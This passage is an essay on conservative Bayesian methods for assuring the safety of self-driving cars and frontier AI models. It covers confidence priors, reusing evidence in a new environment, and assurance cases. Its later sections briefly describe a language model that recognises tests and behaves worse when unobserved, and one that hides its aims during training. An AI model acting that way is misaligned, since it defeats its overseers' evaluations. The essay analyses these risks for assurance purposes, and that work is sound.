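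If φ is no more than 1 − θ, the first case disappears and the method supports no confidence, however long both records are. The two beliefs might not overlap, because B could be worse in every possibility in which the car meets its goal in A. The threshold for φ is 0.1 when θ = 0.9 and 0.4 when θ = 0.6.

So φ has to come mostly from knowledge of the design and of the two environments. Estimating it requires knowing what makes the system fail and whether those conditions are more common in B. Nobody could have estimated φ for freeways from Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles alone, because most were driven on city streets. An engineer who also knew how the software recognised closed lanes, and how freeway closures differ from those in town, could at least have begun to estimate it.

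Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, show how such an estimate might work. They complain that assessors usually either reuse an old record in full or throw it away. In their example, a car has driven through a city in winter, and its makers want to make a claim about summer. Difficult situations, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They use these figures to justify a φ of 0.9. They also assume 80% confidence that the car meets its design goal in each season.

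In that example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds almost nothing. This seems a sensible compromise between reusing the winter record in full and ignoring it. But moving from "9% instead of 14%" to "90% confident" requires judgement, and it depends on the list of difficult situations. For example, the second hospital might have fewer crowded corridors than the first and still be far worse for a robot that can't detect glass.

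### Records that omit the kind of failure

A conservative method can still give an over-optimistic answer if the operational data omit something important. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that watches a self-driving car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous plan. A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

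CBI gives the same result for both logs if the monitor has never failed, but different results after a single failure. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain their earlier confidence in it, an assessor with the coarse log would need roughly 10 billion further decisions without a failure, while one with the detailed log would need about 10 trillion.

That comparison assumes the assessor knows, from experience with similar monitors, that a good monitor has more than a negligible chance of making each of the two errors. Without that knowledge, no amount of further success restores any confidence. Good monitors might never allow a dangerous plan, in which case allowing even one would prove that this monitor is not good. An assessor using the coarse log would miss this possibility and wrongly conclude that confidence can recover.

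CBI guarantees the most cautious answer only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor puts into it. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend that an assessor whose log counts failures without recording their kind repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. The resulting answer is conservative, but it may be zero.

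They also examined the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor doubts this at all, confidence first rises as the clean record grows, then falls, eventually to zero. A poor monitor can go a very long time without failing if it stays in easy conditions, so an extremely long clean run may be stronger evidence that the conditions were easy than that the monitor is good.

### Extending confidence in steps

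A similar calculation can guide bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation helps to justify the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much further operation each period can justify. In the simplest version, the assessor states only a probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. A system without such faults will never cause an accident through its own design. Otherwise, its failure rate is unknown, and the method assumes the least favourable one.

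They call the distance ahead that the record supports the "confidence horizon". This table gives the starting probability needed for 95% confidence that no accident will happen before the horizon:

| Horizon, compared with the clean record so far | Probability of no dangerous faults needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 100 times as long | 95% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| The same length | 82% |
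| Half as long | 72% |
| A fifth as long | 50% |

With a starting probability of 92%, a month without accidents supports 95% confidence that the next five will also be accident-free. An observer with no design evidence, using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, would put the chance of that at only 17%. But the first row also shows that the test adds little over long periods. To reach the same confidence for a period 100 times as long as the record, the assessor has to be about 95% confident before the test.

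The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet. One clean year covers the next five if the number of vehicles stays constant, but only about the next year and a half if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, because more vehicles share the same allowance of driving. In another example, a company quadruples production after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. A regulator could use such calculations to limit how fast a company expands.

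The method suits trucks in a mine or cranes in a factory much better than cars on public roads. Bishop and colleagues don't expect substantial confidence that a car's complex learned software has no faults, though they describe an extension for systems whose failure rate is probably very low rather than zero. The basic calculation also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and a single accident removes all the confidence built up by the record.

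Koopman's *SCSC Talk* (2022) rejects "probably perfect" arguments, which start from the belief that the system probably has no faults. It also objects that releasing software updates in phases exposes early users to extra risk. Koopman suggests that companies build up confidence in the safety case as a whole, rather than in the test record.

This objection applies to the calculation because five times the record is still zero before the first mile. For the first passengers and the people around them, the starting probability is the only assurance of safety. If it is 92%, the chance that the fleet ever has an accident caused by its design is at most 8%, but most of that risk could fall in the first weeks.

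Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the early risk can be tolerable from the start. They base this on a British principle that such a risk should then be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They also report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it is based on justified prior confidence, so the disagreement is mainly about when that confidence is justified. Their reply works for a simple system that engineers can verify. But a company with a learned driving system would first have to defend the 92%, and 69 million miles of safe driving afterwards would not show that it had been right to start.

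### Where θ and φ come from

The main objection to these calculations is that θ and φ are judgements. CBI makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it takes θ and φ as given. If an assessor claims 90% confidence in the car's design when the evidence justifies only 50%, then after 69 million clean miles the method gives 95% confidence instead of the justified 68%.

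The best basis for θ is the track record of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of those verified in a similar way turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Aviation and nuclear power have such records. This fraction is most useful for a simple guard, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle ahead, because engineers have built and checked many comparable devices.

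A learned component has no such history, but *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* proposes estimating its failure rate from how often each kind of input occurs in use (the operational profile) and how often small variations of those inputs make the component err. The paper presents this estimate partly as a source of the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need. The estimate still depends on the operational profile, so it would have to be recalculated for a new city.

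When assessors lack numerical evidence, they can question experts systematically. Salako and Muhammad describe asking experts how surprised they would be by particular failures, and cite an American study of nuclear risk that used formal methods to turn expert opinion into probabilities. Assessors can also repeat the calculation with different values. If experts can't decide between a θ of 0.8 and 0.9, the company should plan for 144 million miles rather than 69 million.

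Even careful experts can be badly wrong. Besides Ariane 5, Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. These notorious failures are not a random sample, but they are a good reason to distrust a θ very close to 1.

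Even a modest doubt about the design argument can account for most of the overall risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an argument that the chance of an accident is one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and the true figure is then one in 100, the overall chance is about one in 1,000. Strigini recommends looking for "backup claims" that would hold even if the main one failed. If separate evidence showed that the chance was at most one in 10,000 even if the main argument was wrong, the overall chance would fall to about one in 100,000.

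φ is harder to ground than θ, because it also requires knowledge of the new environment. Weather records can show that summer is drier than winter, but nobody can measure how often an adversary will use an attack that doesn't exist yet. A language model that may recognise tests presents the same problem in a severe form. Here the tests are city A and real use is city B, and φ is the confidence that the model behaves no worse when it believes nobody is testing it. Clean results from tests that it recognises can't raise φ. The evidence would have to come from the model's internals or training, or from an argument that it isn't capable of the harm, and existing methods for the first two are too weak to support a high figure for large models.

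Assessors who rely on test results alone, as some people recommend, still make such judgements implicitly. A regulator who licenses a car for a new city because of its old record, for example, has in effect set φ to 1 without defending that value. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think that expert judgement will inevitably remain part of such decisions. With CBI, the assessor at least has to write the judgement down and can see how much of the conclusion depends on it. If nobody can justify a value for φ, the assessor should treat the claim about the new city as unsupported instead of choosing whichever value allows the release.

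### Assurance cases for vehicles and frontier AI

An assurance case sets out these judgements so that others can challenge them. One branch could defend θ with evidence about the design, another could defend the test record and its oracle, and a third could defend φ by comparing the old and new environments. Salako and Muhammad propose using CBI results as quantitative claims within a larger assurance case.

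For self-driving cars, the main standard for such cases is UL 4600, which covers the evaluation of autonomous products. According to Bishop and colleagues, a company keeps updating its safety case under UL 4600 with feedback from operation. Companies therefore have to keep checking premises like φ as the cars meet new conditions. Koopman (2025) adds that a complete safety case must explain who or what handles a departure from the stated operating environment.

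AutoSens, which organises conferences on vehicle sensors, describes a related proposal called Positive Trust Balance. The proposal is based on the premise that a company will probably have to decide on release before accident data can give high confidence in safety. The company would base its initial expectation of safety on a practicable amount of testing, engineering rigour and a good safety culture, and commit to reducing the remaining uncertainty after release. It would face stricter monitoring requirements later in exchange for needing less confidence at release.

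Developers of the most advanced AI models have borrowed the idea of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these developers have left out much of what makes it work in other fields. In their view, most published proposals base the case that a finished model is safe to release on tests in which its developer found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, for instance by firing birds into engines, but they base their case for safety on decisions they made throughout development to reduce particular dangers.

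As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument that a model will not lead to a catastrophe. It begins with the dangers that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and that it could hide its real aims during training. For each danger, the developer would present controls from development, release and later operation. For the weapons risk, these could start with what the model learns from its training data, followed by training it to refuse dangerous requests and then further safeguards. A named person would have to accept or reject any remaining risk.

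The critique is slightly too harsh on the earlier work. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to decisions about release and noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Their inability arguments also rest on more than clean test results, because they include attempts to train the missing ability into the model. But Feakins and colleagues are right that searching for faults in a finished model produces mainly effects evidence, and that earlier decisions can remove dangers that such a search might miss.

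Their own proposal still partly has this problem. They cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against covert actions as an example of risk reduction. Training is a design measure, but the evidence that it worked is a test result, which evaluation awareness may have improved. An aircraft engineer can usually explain why a stronger part will hold under an untested load, but an AI developer can document every training decision and still be unable to explain why the training will work in untested conditions. A complete record of development therefore doesn't by itself justify a high θ.
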